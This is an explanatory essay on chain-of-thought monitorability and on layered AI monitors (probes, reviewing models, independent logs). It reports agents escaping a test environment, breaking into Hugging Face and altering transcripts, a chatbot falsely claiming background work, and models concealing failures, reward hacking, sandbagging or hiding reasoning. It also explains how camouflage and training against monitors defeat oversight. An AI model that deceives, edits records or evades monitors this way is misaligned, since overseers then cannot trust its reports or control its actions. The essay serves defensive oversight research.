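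Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out evidence that the monitor needed, and more often wrote little or nothing before it answered. When the researchers compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the difference largely disappeared in three of the tests but remained in two others. In one of those two, which used health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that opinion.

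The wording also changed on some coding tasks, where Astra often described a workaround as normal code organisation and Sol described it more explicitly as bypassing a rule. Astra's wording resembles camouflage because it makes a violation sound like routine work, but OpenAI calls it only mildly euphemistic and not necessarily deliberate. How the monitor separated acceptable from unacceptable code explained more of the difference on these tasks.

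Astra's higher scores for monitoring actions have several causes. In two tests, its final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them, which is a real improvement. In another, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less well. In a fourth, Sol scored lower mostly because the monitor missed two cases.

These results only partly support the idea that the advantage shrinks as models gain control over their reasoning. Astra has more control and is harder to monitor, but most of the loss in these tests came from missing reasoning, not disguised reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when researchers instructed it to. The company has found no evidence that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so harmful tasks that require long reasoning should be harder to conceal.

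Fewer tasks now require written reasoning. With reasoning switched off, Astra could complete a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including some that required an immediate numerical answer. AISI's tests suggest that models may now be able to complete tasks about ten times as long without written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't plan to let users switch reasoning off, but Astra can write very little reasoning even with the setting on.

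Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the reduction in written reasoning was unintentional. Another news outlet had reported that a new technique for improving Astra's performance may have made its reasoning less transparent, which OpenAI disputes.

The decline in monitorability also complicates the evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Better behaviour and worse detection would both reduce the number of flags. Suppose 100 tasks involve serious misbehaviour. If the monitor's true positive rate falls from 80% to 40%, the number of correct flags falls from 80 to 40, even though behaviour hasn't changed.

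Those rates are invented, and nothing in the tests suggests that detection fell that far. OpenAI also has evidence of better behaviour from tests of whether Astra stays within its permissions. Still, researchers need a check that doesn't rely on the same monitor before they can attribute the lower number of flags to better behaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI seems to be understating how much monitorability has been lost.

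OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses beyond a limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in training carries over to other settings.

### Why monitorability may keep falling

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned in 2025 that the ability to monitor models' reasoning might be fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* examined which decisions matter. It measured how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they control the reasoning they write.

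One influence was the quality of the base model, measured by perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to minus the predictability score used to detect machine-written text, so a model with lower perplexity predicts text better. Models with lower perplexity performed better without written reasoning, as did models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning.

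OpenAI acknowledges that both measures are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. A model that can work without written reasoning may still write it, and one that can control its reasoning may have no incentive to mislead anyone. Even so, the company concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

The finding on reinforcement learning differs from earlier results. In the December 2025 study, monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large training runs and then changed little. In results from March 2026, reinforcement learning had made a small model much worse at controlling its reasoning. These results may be compatible, because the models and measures differed, and the 2025 study included a warning that much larger training runs might still cause harm. But it is risky to use any one of them to predict how reinforcement learning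 will affect a new model.

Developers can avoid grading a model's reasoning, but lowering perplexity may be harder to avoid because it is the direct aim of the first stage of training, which produces the base model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity tend to be better at working without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish figures for both. This evidence is a correlation, and newer models tend to differ from older ones in many ways at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement in that ability lower perplexity caused.

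AISI has studied the same question from outside the companies. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues assessed how oversight of AI might change, using a literature review, internal analysis and interviews with 25 experts. AISI then tracked the properties that support monitorability in pre-release tests of leading models. By December, Taylor and colleagues found that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

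This evidence is valuable because AISI doesn't sell the models and has tested models from different developers. But it concerns a property that monitoring relies on and doesn't measure a monitor's error rate. If a model can do ten times as much without written reasoning, a monitor won't necessarily miss ten times as much misconduct. Some of the newly possible tasks may involve actions that are easy to recognise as harmful, while others may leave no useful evidence.

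### Training that makes reasoning more informative

Training can also raise monitorability. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that the early stages of reinforcement learning sometimes make reasoning more informative across several families of models, even though the training doesn't target this. The effect depended strongly on the training data. Diverse data and instruction-following tasks were critical, and training on extremely hard tasks barely improved monitorability. Allowing longer texts during training could also reduce the gain, even when it improved performance.

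Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, pursued the improvement directly by rewarding a model for reasoning that helps predict its own output. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The method then calculates how likely the model would be to give each answer after each chain of thought. The basic reward is

reward = (1 / length of the answer) × ln( P(answer | its own reasoning) / average of P(answer | reasoning) over all the chains )

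Suppose there are four chains of thought, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after the one that it followed and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the logarithm is ln(0.8/0.3), or 0.98. If the answer had a probability of 0.8 after all four, the logarithm would be 0, because knowing which reasoning the model had written would not help predict the answer.

The training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, so that a few very clear ones can't compensate for many empty ones. It uses no misconduct labels or monitor verdicts, so it doesn't directly reward the model for evading a particular monitor. The model could still earn the reward by inventing a private code, in which a harmless phrase stands for a certain answer. To discourage this, the method penalises the model when the same chain of thought starts leading to different answers.

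The researchers tested the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that they had first trained to conceal its failures. The model often wrote code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and its reasoning contained no sign of this. The table shows how well a monitor could identify these failures from the reasoning alone.

| Further training | Concealed failures flagged | Other answers flagged | g-mean² | Likelihood ratio |
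|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Reward without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| Reward with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% | 0.36 | 9.6 |

The version without the penalty has the higher g-mean², but it would be less useful where failures are rare. If 1% of answers were concealed failures, 2.7% of the monitor's flags would be right without the penalty and 8.8% with it. The model trained with the penalty also wrote more code that passed the hidden tests.

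Longer reasoning explains little of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded the model just for writing more, its reasoning reached almost the same average length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the failures. This also suggests that the benefit of longer reasoning in OpenAI's tests depends on whether the extra text contains relevant information.

In a second experiment, Anwar and colleagues addressed the kind of short reasoning that made Astra harder to monitor. They trained a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to shorten its reasoning, then applied their method. An LLM judge rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On a set of difficult science questions, shortening lowered the average rating from 3.79 to 3.48. Further training with their method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered less of the loss,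 42% and 24%, on two sets of questions unlike those used in training.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the monitor's error rates, because LLM judges can respond to style and the original loss was small. Bakker and Anwar (2026) add in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a December summary of the research, that the method also helped with models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately damaged. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning influenced the final answers more.

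The improvement could come from a model describing misconduct that it previously concealed, or from it switching to behaviour that is easier to describe. Either would help, but only the first would reveal an existing problem. Even after the training, the monitor missed 63% of the small model's concealed failures. The method also makes reasoning informative about the output as a whole, but that information may not include the property that matters to a monitor, such as whether a wrong answer was deliberate.

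## Combining monitors for a model that cannot be trusted

An untrusted model may report that it has finished a task whether or not it has, so its report is weak evidence. The same applies to its code comments and the summaries it gives users. Overseers can still use all of these, but as claims to check against evidence the model didn't write.

### Records outside the agent's reach

A model can make false claims even if it has no plan to harm anyone. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited several hours before the model admitted that it couldn't do the work. Checking for any work in progress would have revealed the problem much sooner.

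| What an agent may claim | A record from another source |
|---|---|
| All the tests passed | The test server's own results |
| It deleted only temporary files | The operating system's list of file changes |
| It contacted no outside service | A traffic log from a separate network device |
| A long job is half finished | The partial output, or the computing time used so far |

These records are useful only if the agent can't change them. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests left their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, relied heavily on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule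 out that it had missed more skilful ones.

A safer system sends each record to a separate machine as the event happens and does not permit the agent to edit or delete it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident concludes more broadly that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

Independent records also have gaps. A traffic log may show that an agent contacted a server but not why, and no log records whether an agent withheld effort. To learn either, overseers need evidence from the agent's reasoning or internal states.

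Sometimes the missing evidence comes from the people affected. In another of Sheahan's cases, a user gave ambiguous instructions for a spreadsheet macro, and the model wrote one that deleted entire rows. The problem became clear only when the user complained about the lost data. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. A user's mood is a weak signal, but it comes from someone other than the model. It would probably miss flattery, which can leave users happier.

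### OpenAI's monitors in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents with GPT-5.4, one of its most capable models at the time. The monitor read everything an agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. OpenAI sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, the system had reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions and found every case employees had reported, plus others they hadn't.

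The comparison with employees' reports probably overestimates the monitor's true positive rate, because people tend to notice conspicuous cases, which are probably easier for a monitor too. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few reports. If employees reported only 20 cases and the monitor found them all, its true positive rate could still be as low as 86%. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet confidently measure how much the system missed in open-ended traffic.

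By July, OpenAI had a model that could work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes cases in which each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the entire session as it develops. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false.

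The Hugging Face break-in happened in a test environment where OpenAI wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitor. Henry notes that OpenAI believes the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own judgment in hindsight, but it shows how much coverage matters. A monitor that catches 95% of the misconduct it reads, but reads only 80% of the traffic, catches 76% overall.

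The system OpenAI described in October has four automated layers, starting with activation probes, before a case reaches people. The table shows what these kinds of monitors can generally read and what they cost.

| Kind of monitor | Evidence it can read | Main cost | What it can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | The model's internal states as it works | Little computing, but access to the model's internals | A score |
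| Reviewing model | Messages, tool calls and reasoning | A second model has to read each session | A verdict with reasons |
| Investigating agent | Files, logs and related sessions that it chooses to open | Many model calls for each case | A case file |
| Human reviewer | Any of these, and interviews with the people involved | Staff time | A decision |

Starting with the monitor that uses the least compute saves a great deal of work, but each layer can miss some misconduct. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 sessions contain misconduct. A probe passes on 95% of the sessions with misconduct and 5% of the harmless ones. A reviewing model then passes on 90% of the misconduct it receives and 1% of the harmless sessions. An investigating agent passes on 95% of the remaining misconduct and 5% of the remaining harmless sessions.

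| Layer | Sessions it reads | Misconduct passed on | Harmless sessions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 1,000,000 | 950 | 49,950 |
| Reviewing model | 50,900 | 855 | 500 |
| Investigating agent | 1,355 | 812 | 25 |

People have to examine only 837 cases, and nearly all of them are real misconduct. But the system missed 188 cases of misconduct, or 19%, although no layer missed more than 10% of what it received. Adding another layer to a chain like this can only lose more cases. To catch more, the operator has to let some cases skip a layer, for example by sending the reviewing model a random sample of sessions that the probe did not flag, or by acting directly on an alarm from the network log.

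A monitor's speed matters too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If a monitor took an hour to raise the alarm that prompted the order, it would account for nearly all of the delay.

### How an activation probe works

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, which changes from one layer of the model to the next. A developer who wants to detect deception, for example, collects deceptive and honest texts, runs the model on them and records the vectors at a chosen layer. The simplest probe then subtracts one average from the other:

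w = average vector for the harmful examples − average vector for the harmless ones

The result is a direction in the space of possible vectors. To score a new token with vector h, the probe multiplies the matching numbers in w and h, adds up the products and subtracts a constant c:

score = w · h − c

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the harmful average is (4, 1) and the harmless average is (2, 2). Then w is (2, −1). Setting c to 4.5 gives a score of zero halfway between the averages. A token with the vector (4, 2) scores 8 − 2 − 4.5, or 1.5, which puts it on the harmful side.

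A probe that reads a vector of 5,000 numbers needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, while a reviewing model with 10 billion parameters would need roughly 10 billion. But *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) points out that continuous monitoring is practical only if the probe is part of the software that runs the model.

The probe also has to turn thousands of token scores into one score for a session. If 50 tokens out of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is only 0.025, so the ordinary text hides the harmful passage. Using the highest score would catch the passage, but a single odd token could then cause a false alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) lists intermediate methods, including moving averages and attention mechanisms that learn how much weight to give each token. In its experiments, existing probe designs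 had difficulty moving from short texts to long ones. Google used the findings in probes that screen for misuse of Gemini.

Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes software with two ways of running probes in a live service. An inline probe can stop a response before the next token appears, but the user has to wait for the probe to run. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but the model may have already acted by the time it raises an alarm. The operator also has to decide whether to let a response through when an inline probe takes too long. Letting it through leaves a gap in the monitoring, while blocking it interrupts honest users.

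### What probes detect

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in their test sets, but the researchers still considered it too weak to be a robust defence against deception.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking (also called specification gaming). Goodfire, which sells tools for examining models' internals, found the probes' direction by taking the difference between averages over simple artificial coding examples. To see what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. They found passages about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests and about a program that cheated by hiding information. The probes caught some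 cases that language models reading the chain of thought had missed.

Goodfire counted reward hacking in 50% to 96% of sessions, depending on the model and benchmark. False alarms matter little when at least half of the sessions contain reward hacking. The same probe could be much less useful for finding sabotage that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

A probe may also have learned something its developer did not intend. If all the harmful training examples are about computer break-ins, it may respond to the subject instead of the user's intent and flag people who are defending their own systems. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* identifies this as a particular difficulty because legitimate and prohibited security work can be so alike. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a result in which an AUROC of 0.998 did not establish that the probe was identifying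 malicious content.

A monitor can depend less on examples of misconduct if it detects a state that comes before misconduct. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studies an internal signal that a task is "going badly", found without any examples of reward hacking, and changes the signal directly to test whether it causes reward hacking. A monitor based on this signal might work on new kinds of cheating, but it would presumably also respond to honest agents that are struggling.

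Probes also go out of date because training changes what a model's activations mean, so a developer has to test, and perhaps retrain, the probe after every update. *hacktrace* (2026) notes that studies have raised doubts about how well probes trained on one model's data work as the agent changes. A company that only rents access to a model usually can't use probes, because it receives the model's text but not its activations.

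*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to make a model's internal states readable without deciding in advance what to look for. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation vector in words, and another learns to reconstruct the vector from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but these aren't necessarily true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

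These methods are new. Henry quotes a December 2025 warning from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, which are typical of agents' work. Nobody appears to have examined the main model's internal states during or after the Hugging Face incident.

### When two monitors make the same mistake

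Suppose two monitors each miss 20% of harmful cases, and the operator investigates a case if either monitor flags it. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the same text misleads both, they may miss exactly the same 20%, and the second monitor adds nothing. For anything in between,

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is each monitor's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%.

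Camouflage produces this kind of correlation. Suppose a quarter of harmful cases come with text that makes them look routine. Two monitors that read the text each miss 65% of these cases and 5% of the other harmful cases, so each misses 20% overall. Now suppose a monitor that reads network logs replaces one of them, and misses 20% of harmful cases whatever the agent writes. The table shows the share of harmful cases that both monitors in each pair miss, assuming their errors are otherwise independent.

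| Pair of monitors | A quarter of cases camouflaged | All cases camouflaged |
|---|---|---|
| Two that read the agent's text | 10.8% | 42% |
| One that reads the text and one that reads network logs | 4% | 13% |

The last column matters more for an untrusted model because the model chooses what it writes. An overseer can't assume that only a quarter of the model's misconduct will come with reassuring text just because that was the share in a test. The pair of monitors that use different evidence does better in both columns, even though all the monitors have the same miss rate in the test.

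Monitors that read different evidence don't necessarily make independent errors. A probe reads a model's internal state instead of words, but the model computes that state from the words it is given. Karne's experiments on Qwen3Guard showed that a model's internal state can respond strongly to whether a request is blunt or indirect. A probe and a text monitor could therefore miss the same indirect request. The operator has to run both on the same harmful cases and count how many they both miss.

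Monitors based on the same model are especially likely to share errors. A model that doesn't see a problem with its own plan may not see one as a monitor either, and an untrusted model might deliberately choose not to report a copy of itself. An older model from a different company would be less likely to do this, but it might also be less capable. In Sheahan's tests, more capable judges found more real problems and rated their severity more accurately. OpenAI has dealt with this trade-off by using its strongest models as monitors and also running older ones on the same sessions. Another option is to give a weak monitor more computing time. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that this helped it monitor a stronger agent, and helped more when it could read the chain of thought.

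### False alarms and reviewers' time

The operator also has to decide how to combine the monitors' verdicts. The table uses two monitors with independent errors, each with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, and 1,000,000 sessions that include 1,000 cases of misconduct.

| Raise an alert when | Misconduct caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
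| One monitor, used alone, flags the session | 800 | 9,990 | 7.4% |
| Either monitor flags it | 960 | 19,880 | 4.6% |
| Both monitors flag it | 640 | 100 | 86% |

An operator can use different rules for different situations. A flag from either monitor could be enough to save the records and order a closer look, since this does little harm if the flag is wrong. Automatically shutting down a week's work might require flags from both. If an action can't be undone, such as deleting backups, a single flag could be enough to pause it.

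People can check only a tiny share of what agents produce. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents that covered 481 million transcripts. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 8,000 people a full year. Even the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were too much for METR's team to read unaided, since many ran to millions of tokens. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and was still unsure whether the AI's findings were reliable.

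Text that misleads the monitors may also mislead a person who reads only the agent's transcript or another model's summary of it. It would be safer to show reviewers the file changes and network connections before the agent's explanation of them.

False alarms also affect users, who are likely to get into the habit of telling a monitor to continue if it often pauses honest work. OpenAI made its July system deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. But each such adjustment could also let more misconduct through, so the operator should repeat the tests for misses afterwards.

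### Testing the monitors

OpenAI tests its October system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and samples of current internal traffic, and has people try to find its weaknesses. Each kind of test can make a monitor look better than it is.

Recorded incidents are realistic, but developers often build a monitor in response to the same incidents they test it on. In July, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI notes that the model may not misbehave again in a replay. Only the replays in which it does can show what the safeguards miss. Keeping some incidents from the people who build the monitor would make the test stricter.

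Simulated attacks provide harmful cases with known labels. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's March monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, so that test can't show whether a later monitor is better. An untrusted model's real misconduct may also look different from these simulations. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one team prepares the models and another tries to identify which ones have a hidden problem. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also uses adversarial audits, combined with fixed tests and monitoring.

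Auditors can look for misses directly by reading unflagged traffic, but misses may be extremely rare. In the chain of layers above, the probe held back 949,100 sessions, of which 50 contained misconduct. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50, auditors would have to read about 57,000 randomly chosen sessions, which would take 1,900 hours at two minutes each. They can improve their chances by concentrating on sessions that scored just below the threshold or gave the agent dangerous permissions. They still need a separate random sample, because successful camouflage may produce a very low score.

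To compare monitors fairly, researchers set each one's threshold to give the same false positive rate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used a rate of 2% for monitors detecting cheating on coding tasks. Without seeing the model's reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of the cheating by the open model gpt-oss-20b on one set of tasks, but only 61% of the cheating by models trained to have a particular character. A catch rate measured on one model may therefore be far too high for another. Showing the reasoning made no difference to two stronger monitors, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the benefit OpenAI found from reading the chain of thought doesn't appear in every test.

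A fixed false positive rate is imprecise when it is estimated from few harmless examples. The researchers had 187 harmless sessions on those tasks, so a 2% rate amounts to three or four false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 5%. That is precise enough for comparing monitors, but in a service with a million harmless sessions a day, it could mean 10,000 daily false alarms or 50,000.

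A probe with a low error rate per token can still raise false alarms in too many sessions to be useful. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 and its errors are independent, 86% of harmless sessions with 20,000 tokens will contain at least one false alarm. The real share would be lower because errors on neighbouring tokens usually occur together. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* argues for checking exactly what an alarm refers to before treating a good test score as a working alarm. It also cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could make agents less successful, so operators need to test the interventions as well as the detection.

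### Training a model against its monitor

If a developer penalises a model in training whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to hide its misconduct instead of stopping it. This happened when Baker and colleagues applied this kind of penalty to a model's reasoning.

In one experiment cited by *hacktrace*, however, a penalty based on a probe nearly eliminated reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) examines such penalties in environments with a deliberate loophole, so the researchers know whether a model has cheated. They compare probes and LLM judges with simulated monitors that are right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time.

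A simplified calculation shows why the monitor's accuracy matters. Suppose cheating always passes the tests, an honest attempt passes with probability p, and passing earns a reward of 1 unless the monitor flags the attempt. If the monitor is right with probability a, cheating earns 1 − a on average and an honest attempt earns pa. The honest attempt earns more only if p is greater than (1 − a)/a.

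| Monitor's accuracy | Honest work pays better if it succeeds more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | 11% of the time |
| 70% | 43% of the time |
| 50% | Never |

Even a 90% accurate monitor would leave a model with a reason to cheat on the hardest tasks. Real monitors may also do worse than the simulated ones, whose errors are random. If a probe always misses one kind of cheating, a model can learn to cheat that way every time, and the probe's average accuracy no longer describes its performance.

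A developer who trains a model against one monitor should keep another out of training and use it only for checking. The developer should also avoid choosing between versions of the model by how rarely the second monitor flags them, because repeated selection of this kind would favour versions that the monitor fails to catch, even without training against it.

### Should the law require monitorability?

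The incidents of 2026 have led to calls for stricter rules. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI must not become more capable at the expense of our ability to scrutinise it, because systems that cannot be monitored undermine accountability. They cite the attack on Hugging Face and incidents in which Anthropic's and Google's agents gained access to other organisations' systems. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) objected to reports that OpenAI was exploring a technique that would reveal less of a model's reasoning. OpenAI has disputed those reports.

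There is a good economic argument for a legal requirement. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI monitored its tests, yet it suffered the break-in. A developer bears the full cost of better monitoring, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders. It may also lose customers if its competitors don't pay for better monitoring too. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country.

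Making models easier to monitor could be expensive, partly because of the "monitorability tax" of running a smaller model that reasons for longer. If the smaller model cost a third as much per token but had to write six times as many tokens, each answer would cost twice as much. The people Taylor and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about whether developers will move to models that reason in internal states instead of words. If such models are much more capable, a rule requiring readable reasoning would mean giving up that extra capability, and other countries might not adopt it.

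Monitorability can also conflict with other safety measures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of process supervision, in which developers reward good reasoning steps (*FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2026). This might make a model safer while making its reasoning less reliable as evidence. The Forum recommends more research on monitorability but accepts that other considerations may sometimes matter more.

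A law would also need a measure of monitorability, and Guan and colleagues have already had to correct one apparent decline that came from mislabelled cases. A required minimum score would give developers a reason to train for it, and a model could learn to write reasoning that passes the test but reveals little about misconduct. Publishing the results of several tests instead would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

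Rules about records look easier to justify for now. An inspector can check whether a developer keeps logs that its agents can't alter, whether monitors cover test environments as well as finished products, and whether outside investigators can query a model after a serious incident. METR could not query the main model in the Hugging Face case, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. These rules would still cost money and require developers to store sensitive user data, but they wouldn't depend on how future models reason.
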